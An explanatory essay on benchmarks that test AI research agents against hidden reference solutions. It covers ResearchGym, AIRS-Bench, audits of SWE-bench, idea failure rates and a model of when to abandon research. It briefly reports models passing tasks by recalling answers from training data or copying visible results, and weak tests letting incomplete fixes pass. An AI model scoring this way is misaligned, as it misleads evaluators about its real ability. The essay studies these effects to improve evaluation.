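# Guaranteed feasibility in machine learning research tasks built around reference solutions

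## What does a reference solution guarantee?

Much of machine learning research is a search for methods that outperform existing ones. Researchers now test whether AI agents, which are language models that work through a task over many steps by writing and running code, can do this search on their own. Most of these tests are benchmarks, fixed sets of tasks with a common way of scoring. In most of these benchmarks, the designers already have a working solution to each task, so they know that it can be done and roughly what a good score is. In ordinary research, someone may work for months to improve a method and then find that no improvement was possible.

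A typical task gives the agent a written goal, starting code with data, and a baseline, which is the existing method or starting score it has to beat. The task also sets a budget of time, computing power or money, and includes a grader, a program that scores the agent's output. The designers have a working solution, called the reference solution, that the agent does not see. They usually treat its score as full success and call it the score ceiling, though an agent may exceed it. The feasibility guarantee is the assurance, stated or implied, that the task can be done with the resources given.

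### A task from the agent's side

*ResearchGym* (Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan, 2026) built five such tasks by deleting the new method from the public code of recent conference papers and asking agents to come up with a method of their own. One of the five concerns tokenization. A tokenizer cuts text into units from a fixed vocabulary before a language model processes it. That vocabulary is usually built by merging characters that often occur together, so common words stay whole while rare words are split. In materials science, rare words carry much of the meaning, but a standard tokenizer cuts "germanium" into "german" and "-ium", which are unrelated to the element.

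The agent gets a description of this problem and a set of fixed conditions: the model must be SciBERT, a language model for scientific text, and the vocabulary must have exactly 31,090 entries. It also gets code that loads the data and runs existing tokenizers, and tables of those tokenizers' scores with blanks for the agent's own. The primary task of the 12 sub-tasks is to pick out named entities, such as the names of materials, in two text collections, MatScholar and SOFC. The score is F1, which combines the share of the entities that a system finds with the share of its answers that are correct. Micro-F1 pools all the decisions, while macro-F1 averages over categories so that rare ones count as much as common ones. Averaged over the two collections, the strongest baseline, a tokenizer called WordPiece, has a micro-F1 of 83.5 and a macro-F1 of 84.4 out of 100. The agent has 12 hours and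 $10 of model calls, and it may run the grader any number of times. Its general instructions say that the results "should beat the baselines with a significant margin", which strongly implies that this is possible.

What the agent does not get is MATTER, the method that Oh, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Incorporating Domain Knowledge into Materials Tokenization*, proposed for this problem. They took about 80,000 names and formulas from PubChem, a chemical database, collected some 42,000 scientific papers by searching for those terms, and trained a detector on the result. For a word $w$ that it takes for a material concept, the detector gives a probability $\hat{y}$. Before the merging starts, MATTER raises the word's count:

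$$\text{freq}_{\text{mat}}(w) = \text{freq}(w) + \lambda \cdot \frac{\hat{y}}{1-\hat{y}}$$

With $\lambda = 1$, the setting that worked best, a word rated at 0.9 gains 9 occurrences and a word rated at 0.99 gains 99. Rare chemical names such as "germanium" then rank high enough for the algorithm to merge them into whole words. On the primary sub-task, MATTER has a micro-F1 of 84.9 and a macro-F1 of 85.35, so the baseline is only 1.4 points below the score ceiling on one measure and about 1 point below it on the other.

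The agent is not given MATTER, but the paper and code are both on the web. Garikaparthi and colleagues therefore block 29 web addresses for this task alone, and they chose papers from 2025 conferences in the hope that the methods were not in the models' training data.

### Why the answer has to be new, and why someone still has to hold it

These precautions are meant to prevent contamination, where a model that has seen the answer can recall it without doing any research. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) examined 20 benchmarks and found that some base models (models not yet trained to act as assistants) reproduce complete test questions and reference answers that were not in their input. Giving those items zero credit changed the models' ranking. In the controlled experiments of *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (2026), adding a single copy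 of the test set to the training data reduced models' error below the lowest level that the usual scaling trends predict for any amount of clean training. Those models had at most 344 million parameters and the test was a single mathematics benchmark, so the size of the effect may not carry over to the largest systems.

Research tasks are more exposed to contamination than most. The survey *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) puts the highest risk on benchmarks that ask agents to reproduce or rediscover published results, because the papers containing those results are very likely in the training data. An agent with a search tool can also come across the answer during the test. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (2026) distinguishes among search results that reveal only a benchmark's name or question numbers, pages that contain the source of a question, and pages that contain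 the answer.

Some evidence points the other way. *ReplicationBench* (2025), a test built on astrophysics papers, had agents guess the numerical results without running code. They recalled fewer than 9% of them, though the designers do not treat that figure as a strict upper bound. When the designers left the key numbers visible in the manuscript, some agents scored at least 15 to 20% higher by copying them. On this benchmark, at least, visible answers inflated scores more than memorized ones did.

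So designers look for problems whose answers are unpublished or appeared too late for the models to have learned them. But a published answer also proves that the task can be done, and an unpublished problem lacks that proof. If every agent scores zero on a new task, the cause could be weak agents, a bug in the grader, a dead dataset link or an unreachable goal, and the score is the same in every case. A private reference solution resolves most of this uncertainty. The designers run it through the grader, and if it earns the expected score, the machinery works and the goal is reachable. Garikaparthi and colleagues did this by putting each deleted method back into its task, and got the original papers' scores with small deviations. For the tokenization task, a deviation has to be well under a point to count as small, because the gap is so narrow. The reference solution also supplies a scale,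 without which nobody could say whether a micro-F1 of 84.9 is mediocre or excellent.

Without a reference solution, it is harder to tell why agents fail a task. In *Into the Unknown*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked scientists for 15 follow-ups to their own papers that no one had yet published, and graded the agents' work against conditions the scientists had written. None of the 135 submissions met all the conditions. Most of these failures are clearly the agents' fault, since 114 submissions failed a check for fabricated or unsupported claims, and honest reporting is possible on any problem. Failures on the scientific conditions are harder to interpret. No known submission meets those conditions, so failing them does not by itself show whether the agent was weak or the conditions were too demanding.

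### Four senses of "feasible"

"This task is feasible" can stand for any of four claims, each stronger than the one before:

1. The goal is logically possible. Nothing in the specification contradicts anything else.
2. Some method reaches the goal.
3. Some method reaches the goal within this budget.
4. The agent's present approach will reach the goal.

A reference solution establishes at most the first three claims. A published result alone establishes only the first two. For example, the scores reported by Oh and colleagues show that a tokenizer can beat WordPiece on these texts, but not how long that takes on one graphics processor. To establish the third claim, someone has to run the method within the task's time and hardware limits, as Garikaparthi and colleagues did for each task.

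Even then, the third claim covers only rerunning a finished method, not the work of finding it. Before they settled on MATTER, Oh and colleagues compared two detectors and a range of values for $\lambda$, and they may have tried other ideas that they left out of the paper. The agent's 12 hours have to cover the reading, the failed versions and the final runs. A human rerun also can't show that $10 of model calls is enough, because a human makes none. The reference solution proves that someone who already knows the method can carry it out within the time and hardware limits. It is a guess, though often a reasonable one, that the budget also leaves enough room to discover a method.

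The fourth claim can fail even when the agent has been told the answer in outline. In one run on the tokenization task, Garikaparthi and colleagues gave the agent a short description of MATTER's central idea. The agent built a simplified version that added chemical terms directly to SciBERT's vocabulary and left the merging step unchanged. It used up its $10 budget in 3.2 hours, much of it on incompatible software libraries. Its micro-F1 was 75.7 on SOFC and 67.5 on MatScholar, well below the baselines of 81.4 and 86.1. A single run cannot show how often this happens.

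### Four ways in which research fails

The senses of "feasible" describe a task before anyone starts work on it. If the score does not improve once work begins, there are again four possibilities, and they call for different responses.

The specification may be impossible to satisfy. If the tokenization task required all 80,000 names and formulas on Oh and colleagues' list to stay whole, with the vocabulary still fixed at 31,090 entries, no method could comply, because each whole term needs its own entry. The useful response would be to point out the contradiction.

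The hypothesis may be false. For example, a team might expect tokenizers refined for general text to do better on materials science too. Oh and colleagues tested two such tokenizers on a group of seven tasks, and overall micro-F1 was 71.4 for SAGE and 67.5 for PickyBPE, against 72.6 for the older WordPiece. SAGE tied with WordPiece on macro-F1, so "does not help" is a safer reading than "hurts". ResearchGym reports that giving agents a tool for running experiments in parallel made the results worse, although in principle it should have sped up the work. Findings like these are negative results, meaning evidence that an effect is absent, a claim is false or a method does not help.

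The effect may be real but too small to show, or showing it may take too much compute. Suppose a tokenizer truly adds 0.1 points of F1, while scores vary between training runs with a standard deviation $\sigma$ of 0.4 points. With $n$ runs of each tokenizer, the standard error of the difference between their averages is $\sigma\sqrt{2/n}$. A 0.1-point gain equals two standard errors only when $n$ reaches 128, whereas a 1-point gain would need two runs of each. The number of runs needed grows with the inverse square of the effect, so a compute budget that is ample for a large improvement can be far too little for a small one. Garikaparthi and colleagues dropped candidate papers whose methods gained only a point or two over the baseline, and others whose experiments ran for days, although the primary gap in their own tokenization task is also about a point or two.

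An agent may also fall short because its approach is bad, even though the goal is reachable. In all three ordinary runs on the tokenization task, the agents tried to protect chemical terms with hand-written text patterns or similar rules, and none of them trained a detector. Their best micro-F1 on MatScholar was 83.25, against 86.1 for WordPiece and 87.8 for MATTER. It is hard to say how much of the shortfall was due to the approach, since no run finished both halves of the primary sub-task and one slightly exceeded the baseline's micro-F1 on SOFC. The remedy for a bad approach is backtracking, which means discarding it and returning to an earlier choice to try another.

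These cases can look much alike to the researcher working on them. When results aren't improving, the researcher has to judge whether to backtrack or to treat the work as a dead end, one that can't reach its goal with the resources available, and abandon the goal. A reference solution removes most of the need for that judgement. It shows that the specification isn't contradictory and, if the designers checked the budget, that at least one approach can reach the goal within it. An agent's hypotheses can still be false or its approach bad, but while enough budget remains, the right response to either is to try something else.

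Guaranteed feasibility affects what a benchmark score means in two ways. The selection effect is the rise in scores that comes from testing only on tasks that can be done. It occurs even if the agent doesn't know how the designers chose the tasks, because the test leaves out impossible tasks on which the agent would have scored zero. The information effect is the change in an agent's behaviour and score that comes from knowing or assuming that the task can be done. An agent that assumes success is possible has reason to keep searching when a researcher without that assurance might sensibly stop.

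## How do designers make sure that a task can be done, and why?

The simplest way to make sure a research task can be done is to take one that somebody has already done and hide the answer. Designers spend most of their effort finding suitable papers and checking that the answer still works after they have extracted it from its original code. Garikaparthi and colleagues describe how they built ResearchGym in enough detail to follow the whole process.

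### From 1,387 papers to five tasks

The designers began with 1,387 papers from 2025 that four large conferences (ICLR, ICML, CVPR and ACL) had selected for talks or similar honours. That was too many to assess by hand, so GPT-5 filled in a form for each paper, with fields such as whether the evaluation was objective, whether the code was public and how much graphics memory the experiments needed. The designers checked 100 of these forms themselves. They then used the forms to narrow the set to 90 papers, dropping surveys, theory and pure analysis, papers without public code or data, and papers whose experiments needed more than 24 gigabytes of graphics memory.

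People assessed those 90 and kept five. A paper had to have results that a program could score, experiments that would finish in a realistic time, and room for an agent to invent its own approach. The designers also wanted variety, so only one of the five tasks is about tokenization. The others concern matching images with text, explaining a model's predictions on time series, learning new categories without forgetting old ones, and reinforcement learning, where a program learns from rewards. Together the five have 39 sub-tasks, most of which repeat a task's main comparison on another dataset or in another setting.

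The designers removed each paper's method from its public code but kept the baselines and the scripts for fetching data and computing scores. They reran the restored method, which showed that nothing essential was missing. They also confirmed that the starting code ran and searched it for leftover hints, such as comments or file names, that could give the method away.

Every run takes place in a container, a sealed software environment with the main libraries already installed. The designers did this because a failure caused by a missing library is weak evidence about an agent's ability to do research. The precaution only partly worked, since the hinted tokenization run still had trouble with libraries.

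Garikaparthi and colleagues then use the paper's own score as a "soft upper bound" and the strongest baseline's score as the lower bound.

GPT-5 attempted each of the five tasks three times. It beat the strongest baseline on the primary sub-task in 1 of the 15 runs, and on average it produced valid results for 26.5% of the sub-tasks. The one success was on the time-series task, where two metrics were combined. The agent scored 0.589 on the first metric, against 0.448 for the baseline and 0.463 for the authors' own solution. On the second it scored 0.525, below the baseline's 0.573 and the authors' 0.602. The agent's average across the two metrics is the highest of the three, but a researcher who cared mainly about the second would prefer the baseline to the agent's solution.

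Because the designers had rerun each solution, they can rule out an impossible goal as the explanation for the other 14 runs. It is harder to rule out that the budget was too small to discover a solution. Garikaparthi and colleagues resumed the best run on each task with another 12 hours and $10, and the results did not improve, which suggests that the budget was not the main obstacle. This evidence is limited because a resumed run continues with its earlier approach, and a fresh start with twice the budget might have gone differently.

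### Weaker and stronger evidence that a target can be reached

Rerunning a solution for each task takes a lot of work, and other designers rely on results that somebody else obtained. For *AIRS-Bench*, Lupidi, Gauri and colleagues (2026) used the best published score. They searched the leaderboards of PapersWithCode, a site that tracked machine learning results, for datasets with a record set between 2020 and 2025. For each one, they looked up the score in the cited paper, confirmed that the metric and the split between training and test data were the same, and substituted a better result if they found one. They built about 100 tasks this way and selected 20. The agent gets a description of the problem and the data, with no starting code, and has 24 hours on one graphics processor.

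A published record may not be achievable in 24 hours on one processor, and Lupidi and colleagues suspect that some of their tasks needed more time or computing power than they allowed. A record can also be too easy. On a task about forecasting rideshare data, the best published result, an average error of 1.185, came from a general forecasting model that its developers had not trained on that dataset. An agent trained a network on the dataset and reduced the error to 1.153. This was one of four tasks on which at least one run beat the published best. Lupidi and colleagues tested 14 agents and started each one at least 10 times per task, so a single win is modest evidence of ability but good evidence that the target was within reach.

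Later agents have supplied such evidence for another task. Foster, Al Omari and colleagues (2026), in *AI Research Preference Models*, added a component that predicts which of an agent's candidate solutions is worth running. None of the original agents had beaten the record of 94.2% on SVAMP, a set of mathematical word problems. One of Foster and colleagues' agents reached 95.7% by sampling ten answers to each problem from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small language model, and taking the majority answer. The pretrained models that Lupidi and colleagues had stored for their agents included nothing newer than 2021, so the same target may have been much harder to reach in the original tests. A task's feasibility depends on the available materials as well as on time and hardware.

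A human leaderboard gives more independent confirmation that a task can be done than a single paper does. For *MLE-bench*, Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues (2024) took tasks from Kaggle, a website that hosts machine learning competitions. They started with 5,673 finished competitions, excluded those organized by Kaggle community members, and screened the remaining 586 by hand to choose 75. The agent's target is a medal, and in a competition with 1,000 or more teams, a bronze requires a place in the top 10%, so at least 100 teams reached the required score.

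However, those teams were scored on different test data. Kaggle often keeps a competition's test set private after the competition ends. Where it did, Chan and colleagues made a new test set from the public training data, usually by setting aside 10% of it, and checked that a sample submission scored about the same on both. They expect agents' scores to be comparable with the human ones, especially on average, but a threshold could be somewhat too high or too low in any one competition. The conditions also differ, since agents have 24 hours and one graphics processor, while human competitors often use their own hardware.

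A benchmark can consist entirely of feasible tasks and still have a maximum score that almost nobody could match. The overall score in MLE-bench is the share of attempts that earn a medal, so a perfect score requires a medal on every attempt. When Chan and colleagues counted, only nine people had ever won medals in 75 different Kaggle competitions.

In PaperBench, agents replicate published papers. Lupidi and colleagues describe it as 8,316 grading rubrics drawn from 20 ICML papers. The evidence of feasibility is again what the original researchers reported, but here the agent has a description of the method as well as the result. The agent can reach the target through careful engineering if the description is complete and the result was not a fluke, but even a faithful replication can fall short if the researchers left out a crucial setting.

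None of this evidence shows that someone can *discover* a solution within the test's limits. RE-Bench, a benchmark from the research organization METR, comes closer. Lupidi and colleagues list it as having seven tasks in training and programming language models, with 71 attempts by people. If some of those people succeeded under the same limits as the agents, their attempts would show that a capable researcher can find an answer in the time allowed. Open problems, which have no answer yet, are at the other extreme, as are shadow evaluations, in which an agent works on the question of an unpublished paper and the paper's authors grade the result.

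### Turning the target into a score

Tasks use different metrics, so averaging across them requires a common unit, and both ResearchGym and AIRS-Bench define that unit by the best known result. ResearchGym uses a simple ratio:

$$\text{normalized performance} = \frac{\text{agent's score}}{\text{reference score}}$$

AIRS-Bench measures how far the agent has closed the distance to a perfect score, on a logarithmic scale:

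$$\text{NS} = \frac{\phi(s)-\phi(s_{\min})}{\phi(s_{\text{sota}})-\phi(s_{\min})}, \qquad \phi(s) = -\log_{10}\left|s - s_{\text{opt}}\right|$$

Here $s$ is the agent's score, $s_{\min}$ is the worst score any tested agent got in any run, and $s_{\text{sota}}$ is the best published score. The optimum, $s_{\text{opt}}$, is the best value the metric allows, such as 1 for accuracy or 0 for an error. The function $\phi$ rises by 1 each time the distance to the optimum shrinks tenfold, so an improvement in accuracy from 0.9 to 0.99 counts as much as one from 0.99 to 0.999.

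Suppose that a task has an optimum of 1.0, a worst score of 0.5 and a best published score of 0.9, and that an agent gets 0.8. Under ResearchGym's formula, the agent's result is 0.8/0.9, or 0.89. For AIRS-Bench, the distances to the optimum are 0.5 for the worst score, 0.2 for the agent and 0.1 for the published best, so the values of $\phi$ are 0.301, 0.699 and 1. The agent's result is then

$$\frac{0.699-0.301}{1-0.301} = 0.57$$

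The same performance looks nearly complete on one scale but just over half complete on the other. The table shows the results for some other scores on this task.

| Agent's raw score | ResearchGym's ratio | AIRS-Bench's normalized score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 (the worst observed) | 0.56 | 0 |
| 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.57 |
| 0.90 (the best published) | 1 | 1 |
| 0.95 | 1.06 | 1.43 |

The ratio is easy to understand but can make weak results look strong, because it is measured from zero rather than from the baseline. In ResearchGym's task on learning new categories, the agent's best run has a normalized performance of 0.94, but the same ratio for the baseline is 0.99. In the reinforcement learning task, the baseline's ratio is 0.83, so a 0.94 there would be a clear improvement. Garikaparthi and colleagues point out that many of their scores above 0.9 are still below the baseline, and they separately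 report the share of runs that beat it. The ratio also works only for metrics where higher is better. In the rideshare task, where lower is better, the winning agent would score only 0.97, because its result of 1.153 is less than 1.185.

AIRS-Bench's formula avoids both problems, but it makes each agent's score depend on the worst score any agent got. If another agent in the example had scored 0.2, the worst score would drop from 0.5 to 0.2, and the agent with 0.8 would rise from 0.57 to 0.67 without any change in its work. Lupidi and colleagues also count a failed or invalid submission as 0, the same as the worst valid one. Foster and colleagues report that their selection component raised an agent's average on this scale from 0.684 to 0.729. The comparison is informative as long as both averages use the same worst scores, but neither average means that the agent has done about 70% of the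 research.

Both formulas need a best known result. For a question that nobody has answered, there is nothing to put in the denominator.

### The case for a verified solution

A reference solution also helps designers tell whether an agent failed because it is weak or because the task is broken. Two audits by OpenAI suggest that broken tasks are common even in prominent benchmarks. Both audits concern software engineering rather than research, but the tasks have a similar structure, in which a model gets a written task and produces code that an automatic grader scores.

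SWE-bench Verified has 500 problems from the history of open-source Python projects. The model reads a report of a bug or a missing feature and changes the code, which must then pass a set of hidden tests. OpenAI selected these problems in 2024 from a pool of 1,699, with three software engineers reviewing each one to remove unfair problems. In the six months before the audit, the best score had risen slowly from 74.9% to 80.9%, and the company wanted to know whether the remaining failures were due to the models or the dataset.

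In *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), OpenAI audited 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem. They found that 59.4% of the problems had flaws that made them extremely difficult or impossible for any model or person to solve. One problem's tests call a function named `get_annotation`, which is not in the problem description, so a correct fix that uses another name fails. Another problem's description covers one bug, but its tests check for three.

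About 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark, are flawed. If all the others are sound, a perfect programmer who could not guess the missing requirements would score about 84%, only three points above the best score at the time. Flaws in the dataset could therefore explain much of the models' apparent lack of ability. Models sometimes passed such problems, but not always through skill. GPT-5.2 solved 31 that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and its reasoning on one of them shows that it recalled a required parameter from a later version of the software.

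OpenAI then recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation after a second audit, described in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automatic filter flagged 286 of the benchmark's 731 public tasks as suspect. AI agents reviewed the flagged tasks more closely, and a researcher, who made the final decision, judged 200 of them broken. Human engineers, with five reviewing each task, judged 249 broken. Overall, OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken.

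Yet the best models were passing 80.3% of the tasks. If only 70% are sound, at least ten points of that score came from broken ones. Some of these have the opposite flaw to a missing requirement, with tests so weak that an incomplete fix can pass. Broken tasks can therefore raise a score as well as lower it, and an agent's pass does not prove that the task was fair.

Each of these tasks already came with a reference solution, the fix that the project's own developers had written, and that fix passed the tests. Running it through the grader would have revealed nothing wrong with the task about `get_annotation`, because the developers had chosen the function's name themselves. A reference solution proves that some piece of work earns full marks, but someone who has only the task description may still be unable to produce such work. To check whether they can, designers need a person who hasn't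 seen the solution to attempt the task, or at least reviewers who compare the description with the grader line by line.

Tasks like ResearchGym's are less prone to this flaw. Their graders compute a metric such as F1 from the agent's results, whatever method produced them, and the agent can run the grader while it works. In AIRS-Bench, the agent can read the scoring script. Both arrangements make hidden requirements less likely, although an ambiguous description can still mislead an agent.

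The audits also support the case for reference solutions by showing how a working fix helps reviewers find flaws in a task. OpenAI's reviewers examined the SWE-bench Pro tasks using the problem description, the tests and the developers' fix. With a working fix, a reviewer can see exactly which parts of it the tests require but the description omits. Reviewers of an open problem have no such fix to compare with. A verified solution eliminates some of the possible causes of a zero score and makes others much easier to find, although the score remains ambiguous.

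### What the filter removes

Choosing tasks by their solutions excludes every question with a disappointing answer from the benchmark. Oh and colleagues' negative result on tokenizers refined for general text is useful to know, but designers could not make a ResearchGym task of it. The reference score would be lower than the baseline's, and the designers would be asking the agent to achieve something that is unlikely to work, judging by the only available evidence.

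ResearchGym's designers did not set out to exclude failures, but a series of sensible selection steps produced a benchmark in which all five of the original ideas worked. Most of the exclusion happened before they started, since a project whose main idea does not work seldom becomes a paper that a major conference selects for a talk. Their own filters then removed analysis papers, which often contribute an explanation rather than a higher score. Garikaparthi and colleagues give the practical reason that judging such work is subjective and usually requires an expert. AIRS-Bench selects even more directly for success, because a result has to be the best on record to become a target.

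MLE-bench is a partial exception. Kaggle medals depend on rank, so the leading teams receive them even if the data make good predictions nearly impossible. A competition can therefore enter the benchmark without anyone having solved its problem well. But the agent must still outscore other entrants, and it gets no credit for showing that the data contain too little information to be useful.

Designers who give up the reference solution can ask a wider range of questions. About half of the open problems that Lee and colleagues collected are exploratory, such as finding how much hardware noise a quantum algorithm can tolerate before its output fails. The answer to such a question can be valuable whatever it is.

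The filter also determines which habits a benchmark rewards. When designers have verified that a task can be done, an agent that concludes otherwise is always wrong. An agent therefore loses no points for never considering that a task might be impossible, and the benchmark can't measure whether it would recognize a hopeless project elsewhere.

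## What is it worth to know that a solution exists?

Thomas Kuhn described the value of an assured solution in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), decades before anyone tested AI agents on research. He used the idea to explain normal science, his term for the everyday work of most scientists, which extends a theory they already accept. He compared its problems to jigsaw and crossword puzzles, which can test a person's skill only if they have a solution. His counterexample is a jigsaw whose pieces are drawn at random from two boxes. The pieces probably won't fit together however clever the solver is, so failure is no evidence of poor skill. Kuhn thought that a cure for cancer and a lasting peace, though far more important than any puzzle, often fall outside the category because they may have no solution.

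Kuhn's standard that a puzzle must have a solution is a good argument for benchmarks with reference solutions. ResearchGym's tasks meet this standard, while some of the 15 unpublished follow-ups that Lee and colleagues collected may have no solution.

Kuhn's scientists work mostly on problems that they assume have solutions. Nobody holds a hidden answer, so the assumption rests on the theory they share and lasts as long as they accept it. If a project misses the expected result, colleagues usually blame the scientist. In the eighteenth century, for example, scientists repeatedly failed to derive the moon's observed motion from Newton's laws, and some proposed changing the law of gravity at small distances. The field kept the law, and in 1750 one scientist found out how to apply it to the problem. The assumption that a solution existed had kept people working despite the earlier failures.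 It was correct in this case, but it could have been wrong, and they had no way to check.

The mathematician Norbert Wiener wrote in *The Human Use of Human Beings* (1950) that a scientist who knows a problem has an answer is already "some fifty per cent of his way toward that answer". He began with codebreaking, where the most useful thing to know is that a message isn't gibberish, because an enemy may mix in meaningless text to waste the codebreakers' time. His main example was the atomic bomb. He thought the one secret governments might have kept about the bomb was that it could be built, and that once scientists elsewhere knew this, they would need only a few years to build one themselves.

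The fifty per cent is a figure of speech. The explosions showed both that such a bomb was possible and that nuclear reactions were the way to make one, but a feasibility guarantee alone doesn't reveal the method. The guarantee's value depends partly on how often research fails without it.

### How often research ideas fail

The largest count comes from *DeepScientist* (Weng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), which describes an agent system that proposes research ideas, tests the most promising ones and stores the results to guide later proposals. The system worked on three problems, each with a recent published method to beat: identifying which agent in a group caused a failure, making a language model produce text faster, and detecting AI-written text. A language model scored every idea, a selection rule used the scores to decide which to test, and a coding agent added each chosen idea to the published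 method's code. The system generated about 5,000 ideas and tested about 1,100. Of these, 21 improved on the existing methods, or 1.9% of the tested ideas and 0.4% of all ideas. This took about 20,000 GPU hours, or roughly 950 per success.

The low rate isn't due to poor selection. When Weng and colleagues instead tested 100 randomly chosen ideas for each problem, the success rate was effectively zero.

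However, a failed test does not always mean a bad idea. Human experts examined 300 of the failed attempts and found that about 60% had ended early because of implementation errors. Most of the others ran properly but brought no improvement or made the results worse. If that sample is representative, only about 430 of the failures were real tests of the idea, and the success rate among ideas with working code was closer to 5%. Some successes were also small. On the speed problem, the best new method produced 193.90 tokens (word fragments) per second, compared with 190.25 for the published one.

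More recent systems seem to have less trouble with implementation. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) reports that an automated system could run over 90% of the ideas that two Claude 4.5 models proposed for pre-training. But a completed run may not test the idea faithfully. *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (2026) counted an idea as completed if its code returned a valid result, even if the code didn't do quite what the idea described. That project ran 50 ideas from each of three models. Claude 4.5 Sonnet's best idea raised accuracy on a reinforcement learning task from 48.0% to 60.4%, and Claude 4.5 Opus's best idea reduced the prediction error of a small language model from 3.255 to 3.237. Each result shows only that at least one of the model's 50 ideas beat the baseline, which means a success rate of at least 2%.

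*Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report* (2025) describes a smaller effort, in which developers tried about ten ideas for each published paper they wanted to improve on, and one of the ten worked. They were looking for only one success per paper, so the implied 10% success rate is rough.

All of these counts come from AI systems that tested their own ideas. In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) instead recruited 43 researchers and randomly assigned each one an idea to test, written by either a human expert (19 ideas) or an agent based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet (24 ideas). The researchers spent an average of 103 hours on the experiments and each wrote a short paper, which reviewers scored without knowing where the idea had come from. An earlier study had collected scores for the same ideas as proposals. On a ten-point scale for effectiveness, the AI-written ideas averaged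 6.0 as proposals and 4.1 as finished projects, while the human ideas averaged 4.8 both times. The AI ideas' larger drop is statistically significant, but with only 43 projects, the difference between the two groups' final scores is not.

These are review scores, so they don't give a failure rate. The ideas were also easier to carry out than most research, because Si and colleagues had restricted them to new ways of prompting language models and asked for projects that would fit into three months. Of the 66 people who signed up, 23 dropped out, only one because the idea was too vague to carry out. Nearly every idea was therefore feasible, in that a competent person could do the work, but many still produced disappointing results.

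The reviewers' comments help explain the high early scores. Those who read only a proposal often assumed the method would work and rated how interesting the result would be if it did. Proposal scores were mostly only weakly correlated with the later scores for the finished projects. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), experts similarly called the agents' hypotheses cogent and interesting before experiments contradicted them. Newer models may write ideas that hold up better than those of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but the review *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) found no later results for the test that Si and colleagues ran.

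These rates describe ideas, whereas a benchmark guarantees that a goal is feasible. Weng and colleagues' system beat the published method on all three problems even though about 98% of the ideas it tested failed. A researcher whose ideas keep failing might therefore still succeed, or the goal might be out of reach. None of these studies measured how often research goals are out of reach.

### What a solver can infer from the guarantee

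An agent that knows its task is feasible has reason to keep trying while budget remains, and to look for the fault in its own work when an attempt fails. Kuhn wrote that scientists pick problems that "only their own lack of ingenuity" should keep them from solving, and that description is almost literally true of a task with a guaranteed solution.

The guarantee also narrows the search. If the designers checked that a solution fits the compute budget, an agent can set aside any plan that would exceed it, whereas in open research the only method that works may need more computing than the researcher has.

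An agent that also knows the target score can use it to detect bugs. In the tokenization run with a hint, the agent scored almost 19 points below the baseline on MatScholar, which suggests that something was broken. The baseline is enough to reveal a problem that large. A reference score helps with smaller gaps, because an agent that has matched the baseline would not otherwise know that a better score is possible. Checking for bugs is sensible in either case, because many of the failures that Weng and colleagues' experts examined came from implementation errors.

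### A model of when to stop

The reason to keep going is the easiest of these inferences to quantify. Economists study decisions of this kind as bandit problems, named after slot machines. *Strategic Experimentation with Exponential Bandits* (Keller, Rady and Cripps, 2005) analyses a version in which a person divides effort between a safe option with a known return and a risky one that is either good or worthless. The risky option yields rewards at random times if it is good, and none otherwise. The paper's examples include a health authority choosing between an established drug and a new one, and an oil company deciding whether to explore a new site. The longer the person tries the risky option without a reward, the more pessimistic they become about it, but a single reward proves that it is good.

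A research project can be described in the same way. Let $p$ be the probability that the project is feasible. If it is, success arrives at a rate of $\lambda$ per day, so the average wait is $1/\lambda$ days. The chance that a feasible project has produced nothing after $t$ days is $e^{-\lambda t}$, whereas an infeasible project is certain to have produced nothing. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the project is feasible after $t$ days without success is

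$$p_t = \frac{p\,e^{-\lambda t}}{1-p+p\,e^{-\lambda t}}$$

If the prize for success is worth $V$ and a day's work costs $c$, the solver should continue as long as

$$p_t\,\lambda V > c$$

The probability keeps falling until the solver succeeds. Once another day of work is not worthwhile, no later day will be either, so the solver can abandon the project for good.

Keller and colleagues derive a lower stopping point than this because, in their model, a good option keeps producing payoffs after the first success. It can therefore be worth working at an expected loss for a while to find out whether the option is good. A project with a single prize has no later payoffs, so the simple rule is best.

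For a worked example, take a project with a 30% chance of being feasible, a success rate of 0.2 per day, a prize worth 20 days' cost and a limit of 10 days. Feasible projects then take five days on average if there is no limit. Continuing is worthwhile while the probability of feasibility is above $1/(0.2 \times 20)$, or 25%. The solver starts at 30%, which leaves little room for bad news. The probability reaches 25% after

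$$t = \frac{1}{0.2}\,\ln\!\left(\frac{0.3/0.7}{0.25/0.75}\right) \approx 1.3 \text{ days}$$

By then the solver has solved 22% of the feasible projects. It gives up on the other 78%, though it might have succeeded on them with more work. Keller and colleagues find the same kind of mistake in their model, where even the best strategy sometimes drops a good option.

A solver who knows the project is feasible never becomes more pessimistic. Each day of work has an expected return of four times its cost, so they continue until success or the 10-day limit, and succeed 86% of the time. The table also includes a solver who has no guarantee but acts as if they did, never stopping early. Gains are in units of one day's cost.

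| Solver | Projects | Success rate | Days per success | Average gain per project |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knows that the project is feasible | Feasible only | 86% | 5 | 13.0 |
| Doesn't know, stops after 1.3 days | Feasible only | 22% | 5 | 3.3 |
| Doesn't know, stops after 1.3 days | All | 6.7% | 18 | 0.1 |
| Doesn't know, never stops early | All | 26% | 32 | −3.1 |

The days per success include the time the solver spends on failures. The solver who stops early spends an average of 1.2 days per project and succeeds on one in 15, which comes to 18 days per success. The solver who never stops early succeeds almost four times as often but loses money, because 70% of the projects take the full 10 days and produce nothing. Treating every project as feasible is the right policy on a benchmark of feasible tasks, but in this example it is costly elsewhere.

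The model also provides an estimate of what this knowledge is worth. If an adviser could identify the feasible projects in advance, the solver would take on only those, 30% of the total, and gain 13.0 on each, which averages 3.9 per project on offer. Without the adviser, the best available average is 0.1. The advice is therefore worth up to about 3.8 days of work per project, not far below the five days that a success takes on average.

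### Separating selection from information

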